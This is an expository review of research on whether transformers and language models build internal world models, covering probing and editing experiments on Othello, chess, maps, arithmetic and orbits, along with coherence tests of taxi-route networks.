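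The bred network represents left-right symmetry in its early layers and reuses one description for both halves of the face. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output layer, and changing a weight smears the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent.

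Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same problem. When asked to total 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 answered 9 in all three trials. When given 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. Addition shouldn't depend on whether the things are alive, so it looks as if GPT-3 had more than one way of adding. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that a model could have learned a single way of adding or just enough separate ways to cover both cases, and its answers would not show which.

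A network trained on one picture is a weak analogy for a language model trained on trillions of tokens. The picture network had plenty of capacity and only one image to fit, so a shared description of the image's two halves would have helped little. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw trillions of skulls, but leave the question open.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five hidden processes side by side and merged the outputs into a single token at each step, so the network received no hint that there were five. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, and the directions for different processes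 were close to perpendicular. Wider networks with spare capacity gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made tracking things separately less accurate than tracking their combinations. The networks still moved to roughly 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and where the noise was heavy, they expanded to more dimensions only later. They seem biased toward separating things that vary independently, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate.

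This is stronger evidence against entanglement than against fracture. All five processes were active at every step, so the networks had no opportunity to learn the same process twice in two different contexts, which is what GPT-3 seems to have done with addition. The sources were also artificial, and their parts separated cleanly. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for structure present throughout the training data, but much less certain for a principle that appears in thousands of unrelated settings.

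### What skilled action implies

Another argument for world models is based on what a system can do instead of how it was trained. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which achieves a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment.

Their environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and at least two actions whose effects never change over time. The agent sees the full state and follows a fixed policy, a rule that gives an action for each history and goal. Goals can be sequences of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent must succeed with at least $1 - \delta$ times the probability that the best possible agent would. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can question the policy can then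 calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals of 51 steps, the estimate is off by at most about 0.105. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best would need goals of 451 steps to give the same guarantee. The bound is weak for rare events, so an agent's model can leave them out.

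The proof works by giving the agent a choice. For example, a robot might have a key that opens a lock 70% of the time. An investigator tells it either to press a red button and then have the key work at most $k$ times in ten tries, or to press a blue button and then have it work more than $k$ times. The robot should choose blue when $k = 6$ and red when $k = 7$. The value of $k$ at which it switches buttons shows that the key works about 70% of the time, even if nothing in the robot is labelled "70%".

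By contrast, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that pursues only immediate results can reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it is perfect. They also trained agents in an environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose at random, and requires success at far fewer goals.

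The theorem doesn't directly cover pretraining, because a model predicting text is not pursuing goals in an environment. It is more relevant to assistants that carry out long tasks, to the extent that their environments resemble the ones in the proof.

The proof also doesn't show whether the agent uses the model. The investigator calculates the 70% estimate from the agent's answers to many questions, and the agent may never make that estimate itself. A gigantic table that listed the right button for every goal would also pass the test, although looking up an entry involves no estimate of how often the key works. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

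### Checking the forecasts

Some of the sceptics' claims have implications for how models behave. Kumar and colleagues expected fractured representations to do the most harm at the "borderlands of human knowledge", where there is little training text, and to make models clumsy with new material there. In a 2025 essay, Marcus called language models' failure to form robust models of the world crippling and widespread.

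Predicting how a scientific study will turn out is a reasonable test of a world model, because it requires more than repeating known facts. On BrainBench, which asks for the outcomes of neuroscience studies, language models averaged 81.4% and human experts 63.4%, according to *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* Millière and Buckner report that leading models have also matched or beaten people on benchmarks in graduate-level science and advanced mathematics. Whatever flaws these models' representations have did not prevent them from doing well on these benchmarks.

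Kumar and colleagues could document clumsiness only in a much easier task. In April 2025 they asked GPT-4o to replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, and it succeeded in all three trials. When they asked it to do the same with the words of a sentence, it failed all three times. Each time it also changed "am" to "are" or "were" to suit the new subject, as if its grammar had interfered with the instruction. Later models may no longer make this mistake, just as GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's, and the example is weak evidence about how models perform at the frontiers of knowledge.

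LeCun and Browning's claim was about systems trained on language alone, but developers also train assistants with rewards. High scores from assistants therefore don't show whether predicting text alone would have been enough.

The scores also don't show how a model reached its answers. A correct prediction about a neuroscience study gets the same score whether it came from a unified understanding of the brain or from a vast number of narrow heuristics. Millière and Buckner treat success on a task as evidence of the underlying ability, but evidence that later findings can overturn. They are equally cautious about failure, which may come from something incidental to the ability. Kumar and colleagues' networks produced skull images that matched in every pixel, and the difference between the networks became visible only when the researchers plotted the neurons and changed the weights.

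## Finding an internal state and showing that the network uses it

Output alone can't show whether a network has a world model, so researchers use a probe to decode a state of the world from the network's activity. They then edit that state in the middle of a run and check whether the output changes to match. The best-known network in which both steps have worked is a small transformer trained on a board game.

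### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one token for a square, such as C4. The data contained no description of the board, of which squares are adjacent or of discs changing colour. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed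 every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, the retrained network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on unseen games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network layer where it did best, but about a quarter wrong on the untrained network.

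A reader commenting on *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* questioned what such a result could show. Any list of moves determines the position, so the board might correlate with the activity of a network that had learned only the statistics of moves. Comparison with an untrained network partly answers this objection. The untrained network's activity also carries information about the moves, but the probe can't recover the board from it, so training must have put the board into a more readable form. This comparison doesn't show whether the trained network uses the board.

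For the second step, Li and colleagues picked one square in a game in progress. They gradually adjusted the network's activity until the probe classified that square as a different colour, without changing the list of moves. They had to repeat the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards because later layers partly undid it. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12.

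The researchers repeated the test on positions that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because the training data contained no such positions, so the network can't have stored the right moves for them.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they classified pieces by colour, while the network represents them by whether they belong to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify squares as "mine" (belonging to that player), "yours" or empty. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white stayed at about 75%.

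The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves needs to track which discs belong to the player about to move, rather than which are black. A direction that means "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for "black" would have to read that direction in opposite ways on alternate turns, which it can't do with fixed weights. A probe with a hidden layer can combine ownership with whose turn it is. The original probe had therefore probably done part of the computation itself, by working out colours from the ownership that the network represented.

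Editing became much simpler with the right variable. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, which reduced errors from 2.72 per position to 0.10. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors per position.

Researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a network. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this a nonlinear representation, while someone who started from Newton's formula, which uses the squared distance, would call it linear. A failed probe is therefore much stronger evidence against one choice of variable and one kind of readout than it is evidence that the network has no representation of the subject at all.

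Later work extended the decoding result beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without supervision, and the models had learned similar board features.

### Why a good probe score proves little

A powerful enough probe could work out an Othello position from a list of moves alone, as a short computer program can. Its score would then measure the probe's abilities rather than the network's. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on the same activity but with arbitrary labels. For example, they could assign each mountain a random country and use that label in every sentence that mentions the mountain. If the probe gets these labels right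 in new sentences about the same mountains, it can memorise names. A high score on the real countries is then weaker evidence about the network, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with its target. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that was supposed to recognise malignant skin lesions but had learned to react to rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. A probe for malignancy would probably have scored well on that network's activity, even though it would only have detected rulers. Even when a probe finds the right state, the network may not use it.

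Interventions need controls too, because a large enough disturbance anywhere in a network will change its output. One control is a matched random intervention, which disturbs the network by the same amount but uses a random direction or the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If deleting the supposed "Tanzania" direction harms answers about Kilimanjaro no more than deleting a random direction does, the experiment has not shown that the network uses the "Tanzania" direction in particular.

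A comparison with random damage matters more when a deletion only lowers accuracy, because random damage could much more easily have that effect by accident. In the Othello experiments, the researchers compared their edits with no edit, but random damage would be very unlikely to produce the exact set of legal moves for a board they had specified in advance.

### Chess games and maps

Othello-GPT learned from random games, and early attempts to repeat the result with human games went poorly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that those attempts had used too few games and trained networks on the records of 16 million human chess games, fed in one character at a time. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. By the tenth turn, each of 100 sampled games it played had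 diverged from every game in the training data.

A linear probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. In a causal test, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the residual stream, without changing the game record. The share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece rose from about 41% before the edit, when most of the illegal moves were moves of the missing piece, to 92% after it. The edit also made the network's representation of other pawns less clear, so it was less precise than taking a piece off a real board.

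The chess networks also estimated the players' skill. A probe distinguished games between players rated below 1550 from games between players rated above 2050 with about 90% accuracy, compared with 69% on an untrained network. Karvonen then had the larger network play a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from positions reached by 20 random moves. It won 16.7% of the time, and 43.2% when he added a "high skill" direction to its activity. His explanation for the low win rate is that random moves look like the work of bad players, so the network predicted more bad moves. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

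The causal evidence for geography was weaker. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Llama 2, a family of general-purpose language models, and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in the locations of places that weren't used to fit them. For places within New York City, they explained only 36%. Similar probes recovered the dates of historical figures' deaths, of songs and films, and of news headlines.

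Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might come from the probe's training labels rather than from the model. If the model represented only which country each place is in, a probe could learn each country's coordinates from the labels and put every place near the middle of its country. To test for this, they left whole countries out of the probes' training data. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where random placement scores 0.5. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model represents geography itself, since the model might use regional categories, larger or smaller than countries, that don't follow borders.

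They tested for a causal role in single neurons. When they fixed one "time neuron" at various values, the model's guess at the decade of a famous song, film or book changed. They used nine other neurons in the same layer for comparison. They also switched off a "space neuron", which made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". These tests show that some neurons aligned with the map affect the output, but not that the model uses the map as a whole, which the researchers never edited. Chen and colleagues came closer to showing that in the same year, when they edited city coordinates.

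### Many local rules

Even if an edit succeeds, the network might not have a model of the game. It might have only many narrow rules whose combined effect resembles one. Researchers who studied the inner workings of Othello-GPT in 2024 favoured this reading. They traced one neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule covers only those squares, though the same pattern can occur all over the board. It is also sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it.

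The network's later layers contained 610 neurons that detected, almost without error, patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. The researchers who found these neurons couldn't rule out that the network also contained a compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it didn't.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough to find them. But when the researchers edited the network's internal board in these late positions, errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

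In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found something similar in four general-purpose language models. They cite the work on Othello-GPT's rules as a parallel. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and searched for the neurons that mattered most to the answer. About 1.5% of the neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the models' performance. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely.

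No such rule can solve the problem alone. But if one rule makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for even numbers and a third for numbers ending in 8, then all three make 158 more likely. They do the same for 168 and 178, so further rules have to separate these numbers. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the important neurons in the smaller version of Llama 3 into types of rule they had defined by hand.

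Nikankin and colleagues tested this claim with a matched control. For each problem, they switched off neurons whose rules applied to it, and separately switched off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off the neurons whose rules applied. In one model, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training. The models they tested received each number as one token, so they couldn't work digit by digit as people do on paper. The finding may therefore not apply to models that split numbers into single digits.

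### When rules amount to a model

A long list of rules can describe any computation in a finite network, so finding rules can't show whether the network has an internal model. It is more useful to ask how the rules fit together.

In Othello-GPT, many rules contribute to a common record of the board, and later neurons use that record to find legal moves. When researchers wrote a false disc into the record, the predictions changed to match, although no rule had put the disc there. In the arithmetic circuit, some neurons pass on features of a number for later processing, but many directly support particular answers, and Nikankin and colleagues found no common record comparable to the board. Othello-GPT seems to have a model of the position, but the arithmetic experiments revealed no comparable model of quantity.

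The edits tested only how Othello-GPT gets from a board to legal moves. To get from past moves to the board, it appears to relearn the same principle of trapping discs separately for different squares, much like the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues describe. If a world model is structure that corresponds to states and regularities, Othello-GPT does well on states but handles the regularities piecemeal, so it has less than a full model of the game.

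Rules that work on all the moves in parallel could be close to the best that Othello-GPT's design allows. A person would update the board after each move and carry the result forward. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer that did this would need about as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. If a short recipe, such as "do this for every square in every direction", generated all the rules, the list of rules would just be an algorithm written out in full. Gaps and one-off exceptions in the list would support the sceptic.

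The difference also shows up in mistakes. Someone who has mastered carrying and borrowing can subtract any pair of numbers, apart from slips, but the language models failed on some ordinary problems and not on others. The problems they failed had more applicable rules on average, not fewer as Nikankin and colleagues had expected, but those rules gave the right answer slightly less support in total. A good internal state doesn't guarantee reliable output either. Beckmann and colleagues' taxi network had an accurate map and still made navigation errors.

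### General-purpose models

Applying both steps to a general-purpose model is harder, and some of the evidence for world models in such systems comes from outputs alone. In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) asked language models to estimate the mechanical advantage of a pulley system, which is the factor by which it multiplies the force on the rope. The models' exact answers were only slightly better than chance, but their estimates rose and fell with the true values. The estimates depended on the number of ropes and pulleys and not on irrelevant details such as ceiling height.

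In a second experiment, the models compared a working pulley system with a collection of unconnected parts, and 84% of the time they correctly judged that the working system had the greater mechanical advantage. Their explanations, however, treated both systems as connected. Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models use internal world models that are separate from their explicit reasoning. That may be true, but a heuristic about what working diagrams look like could also produce the right choice with a bad explanation. The experiment can't show which is correct, because the researchers didn't decode a representation of the pulley system inside the models and edit it.

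Researchers can apply both steps more easily to the structure of the prompt, because they know what that structure is. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a network that simply added up word vectors would represent them identically. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this by tying each word to a role, such as subject or object. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to reproduce a network's internal vector $v$ with a single equation:

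$$v = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b.$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for a word or number and $r_i$ is a vector for its role. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives different grids for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". The method adds up the grids, and $W$ and $b$ convert the total into a vector of the right size.

With suitable roles, the equation closely matched how seven language models represented lists and sentences. To find out whether a model uses this structure, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. For each problem, they replaced the model's vectors at every layer with vectors from the equation. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task.

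The researchers also edited single parts of the internal state. When the prompt was "−2 + 3 × −4", they subtracted the vector for 3 in its role in the expression and added the vector for 8 in that role. The model then usually answered −34 instead of −14. They also moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, and the model responded as though the prompt had described the subject as polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, about 90% of the edits had the intended effect.

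A flexible enough equation could fit almost anything, so the controls matter. A version that ignored word order did badly wherever order mattered. In small networks trained on lists of letters, a scheme with 729 possible roles did worse than one with 21, so extra parameters don't explain the good fit. The method also often predicted the vectors for combinations that the researchers had held back, such as a familiar letter in a new position, which would be hard to explain if the networks stored each combination separately.

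These results are compatible with the bag of heuristics. The equation describes how a model represents the problem "−2 + 3 × −4", while the heuristics concern how it reaches an answer. A network could hold a problem in an orderly form and still solve it with a messy collection of rules. We also learn little from the equation about knowledge of the world, because it captures who helped whom in a sentence that the user has just supplied. McCoy and colleagues had to propose the roles themselves, and they don't claim to know how the network produces vectors with this structure.

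The analysis of GPT-OSS on six tasks took over 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, so McCoy and colleagues did it for only one model. A full account would also have to cover every other kind of request and the steps that lead from these vectors to an answer.

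## Whether the internal model is coherent

A network can represent parts of the world and use those representations even if they don't fit together. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare how the network continues different texts that describe the same situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that makes this comparison for worlds simple enough to describe completely.

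### Compression and distinction

The test applies to worlds that work as finite automata. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a fixed rule for which tokens can follow each state and which state each token leads to. In a street map, the states are intersections and the tokens are directions such as "north". Where a taxi can go next depends only on the intersection it is at, not on the route it took to get there.

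Let $q(s)$ be the state that a history $s$ leads to, $L^W(q)$ the set of continuations that the world allows from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the set that the network accepts after $s$. The network has recovered the world if, for every valid history,

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q(s)).$$

Networks give almost every token at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

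The equation has two testable consequences. If two histories lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both. This is called compression, and its score is the share of cases in which the test finds no continuation that the network accepts after one history and rejects after the other. If two histories lead to different states, the network should accept different continuations after each, which is called distinction. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some continuation is legal from one state and illegal from the other, provided the automaton has no duplicate states. Distinction has two scores. Precision is the share of the network's differences that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the network reproduces.

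A simpler test, which the Othello researchers used, is to check whether each predicted token is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the whole automaton if it accepts exactly the legal next tokens after every history, but a network that gets them right almost every time may have recovered none of it.

Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Two players drop discs into the columns until the board is full, and four in a row doesn't end the game, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that has no information about the board and gives each column a probability of one in seven would still make a legal next move in more than 99% of all states.

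This program would get a perfect score for compression and zero for distinction recall, because it treats all histories alike. Checking only whether its moves are legal would not expose it until a column filled up. Even on a much smaller board, Vafa and colleagues show two positions that share an enormous number of long legal continuations, although a sequence of only four moves is enough to tell them apart.

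### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used a more realistic world, a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on routes written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. Another learned from "noisy" shortest routes, for which the researchers randomly lengthened streets to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks.

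When given pairs of endpoints that they had not seen in training, the networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. The table gives their results on the older tests, on the new ones (where a perfect score is 1), and on a driving test in which the researchers replaced a tenth of the network's turns with random legal ones.

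| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

The first column is rounded, and no network was perfect. Detours made the two networks trained on purposeful routes far less reliable. Replacing one turn in a hundred cut the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. Detours had little effect on the random-walk network until they became extreme. When the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, 51% of its routes were valid.

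Purposeful routes are poor evidence about a street map because they give a network little to distinguish a legal street that no sensible route uses from a street that doesn't exist. The random-walk network was also trained on far more routes than the shortest-route network, but quantity can't fully explain the difference in results. Counting repeats, the noisy-route network trained on more tokens than the random-walk network, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion.

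The test behind the random-walk network's compression score of 0.50 is strict. For each pair of histories, the researchers sampled 30 continuations, and the pair failed if any of them contained a single token below the probability cutoff. If 2.3% of continuations failed independently, about half of all pairs would fail. When the researchers lowered the cutoff to one in ten thousand, the network scored 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for distinction recall. At one in a million, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because nearly any continuation now passed.

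Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their program started from the real intersections and added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. From 6,400 routes by the random-walk network, it produced a map in which some streets labelled "northwest" ran east and others passed over neighbouring streets. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate and drew a map from those. That map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

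Transformers can pass these tests. Othello-GPT, trained on random games, scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and replacing one move in ten left only 5% of its games valid. Good players avoid bad moves, so their games, like shortest routes, contain little evidence about what else the rules allow.

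General-purpose language models were tested on a small logic puzzle in which three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down the possible arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one solution, but its compression score was only 0.21. This score measures how often a model accepts the same further statements after two sets of statements that leave the same arrangements open. In most cases, GPT-4 accepted some further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. The best of the eight models tested scored 0.53, and all eight could write out their reasoning before answering. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are poor evidence about current models, but they show that a model can solve every one-solution puzzle and still handle the same information inconsistently.

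### An accurate map inside the random-walk network

A map drawn from a network's routes can be tangled even if the network's internal map is accurate, because the network may lose track of where it is on that map. Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the random-walk network and found roughly this.

Averaging the network's activity over many visits to each intersection and subtracting the overall average gave one direction in the residual stream per intersection. The strongest direction at a given moment indicates the network's estimate of the taxi's location. During ordinary rides, this estimate was almost always right.

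To test whether the network uses its representation of the taxi's location, the researchers chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the residual stream and added the second's. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they used the directions of random intersections.

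The network also represents how streets connect. Beckmann and colleagues trained one probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict where a move would lead. The probes predicted the right destination 89% of the time for intersections excluded from their training.

The network uses separate mechanisms to represent the streets and to steer toward a destination. A circular pattern in its activity represents the bearing of the goal. When the researchers set this pattern to a bearing of their choice, the taxi went that way, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they deleted it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the network reached the most distant destinations only 23% of the time, down from 94%.

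The illegal moves come from superposition. The network packs the directions for more than 4,500 intersections mostly into 244 dimensions, so they overlap and interfere. The signal for the true position is usually strong enough that the interference doesn't matter. But the signal weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go, and interference can then make a different intersection the most active one. When that happens, the network picks a move that would be legal at that intersection, even if it is illegal at the true position.

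The model had little training on such situations. Its training rides typically started nine moves from the goal, while the rides used to draw the tangled map typically started 32 moves away. Positions in long rides that were still far from their goal made up 0.1% of all positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the map test, but they accounted for 57% of the failures in that test. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the interference, the probability of an illegal move fell by 63% to 90% in the four main types of failure.

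The network uses similar directions to represent intersections that have the same legal moves, so it tends to confuse them with each other. Many of its errors therefore do no harm, and it can then recover by using its record of the taxi's last few positions.

The reply is most effective against the compression test. In the network that Beckmann and colleagues studied, the score mostly measures how hard the rest of the route is. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same place, of which 94 failed the test. In all 146, the network's activity at the end of both routes correctly indicated the shared intersection, so the errors arose later, on the way to the goal. When they kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and moved only the goal, compression fell from 0.98 for goals up to four moves away to 0.17 for goals more than 60 moves away.

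A high score can also be misleading. Early in training, a similar network scored 0.40 for compression even though fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on the map. Its continuations often agreed with each other even when they were wrong.

### What remains of the original claim

The reply covers only networks trained on random walks. In the two networks trained on purposeful routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read just 13% and 17% of intersections, and their edits usually worked for a similar share. These networks do compute roughly which way to go, but they lack a usable map of individual intersections.

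That judgement depends partly on the method. A trained linear probe read the position correctly 92% of the time in the shortest-route network, close to what Vafa and colleagues had found. But when the researchers used the probe's directions to move the taxi, they succeeded in only about a fifth of trials. The network contains information about the position, but they didn't find it in a form that controls the moves. The original criticism that the internal model is incoherent still holds for these two networks.

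Even for the random-walk network, losing track of position may not explain every failure. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of successful rides under heavy detours rose from 63% to 72%. Either the reinforcement was imperfect or other faults contribute.

The original network may also have had too little training, since it went through its data only once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that performance on these routes generally doesn't settle after one pass. It uses narrower networks with the same number of layers, trained for six passes. One learns by ordinary next-token prediction, and another also learns to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues found that the first lost its place about a third as often as the original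 network, and the second about a sixth as often. Their compression scores were still only 0.52 and 0.56.

The two sides also mean different things by "recovering a map." Vafa and colleagues define it by the sequences a network accepts, and the random-walk network still fails by that definition, however good its internal map is. Their definition matters to a passenger who needs directions, but the reanalysis is more useful for learning what training built or how to repair the network.

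### Chess games chosen to cause mistakes

The compression and distinction scores depend on the choice of cutoff. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoid this choice by considering only the move that a network picks. They call a network sound if that move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so they searched for one by having chess networks play against a program that picks legal moves meant to provoke illegal replies.

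They trained 24 networks on random games, human games and games by chess programs. The networks with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. None was sound, and the program provoked an illegal move from most of them in nearly every game. Playing random legal moves was much less effective against the better networks, so a test with arbitrary detours can miss many errors.

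More data helped, and the networks that seemed most robust had trained on 16 million human games by ordinary next-token prediction. One of these networks made an illegal move in about 38% of games that opened like those in its training data, and in 86% of games that opened with 60 random moves. A tendency to steer play back towards familiar positions had apparently protected it from making more illegal moves. Some other networks became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in training, although the rules of chess don't change at that point.

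These failures were easy to provoke, so they can't be attributed mainly to the strictness of the soundness standard, which a network would fail by breaking a rule even once in a billion games. They don't show whether the networks represented the board incorrectly or represented it correctly but failed to use that representation.

Balogh and Jelasity used probes, which decode the board from a network's internal activity, to test whether the decoded board affects the network's moves. In one set of games, the opponent chose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. This was an ineffective way to make the network play illegal moves. When the networks trained on the most data did play an illegal move, it was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so their activity represented the board more accurately than the move suggested. They conclude that the decoded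 board plays little causal role in most of their networks.

This seems to conflict with Karvonen's chess experiment, in which erasing a piece from the internal board made the network play as if the piece were gone. But the new probes read only the last layer, and the board they find there could be left over from earlier layers that had already used it. The new finding is strong evidence that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee legal play, and weaker evidence that the network never uses its board.

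### Planets without Newton

In physics, very different models can fit the same observations, whereas a street map or a chessboard has one correct description. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force that also applies to tides and cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

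One study trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions at regular intervals. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

The researchers fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small amount of data for a new task, to find out what it had already learned. A few examples fit many possible rules, so how a network generalises from them shows which rules it tends to learn. If this network organises orbits by mass, relative position and velocity, as Newton's theory does, it should easily learn other quantities that depend on them. Across 100 small datasets of this kind, it often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states.

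Force was the most striking case. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun follows

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For five different samples of the network's predictions, the search returned five different formulas. One of them was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses and positions, its predictions led the search to Newton's law all five times.

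Such a search returns a formula even when none fits well, so the five formulas are better evidence that the network had no usable law of force than that it had five strange laws.

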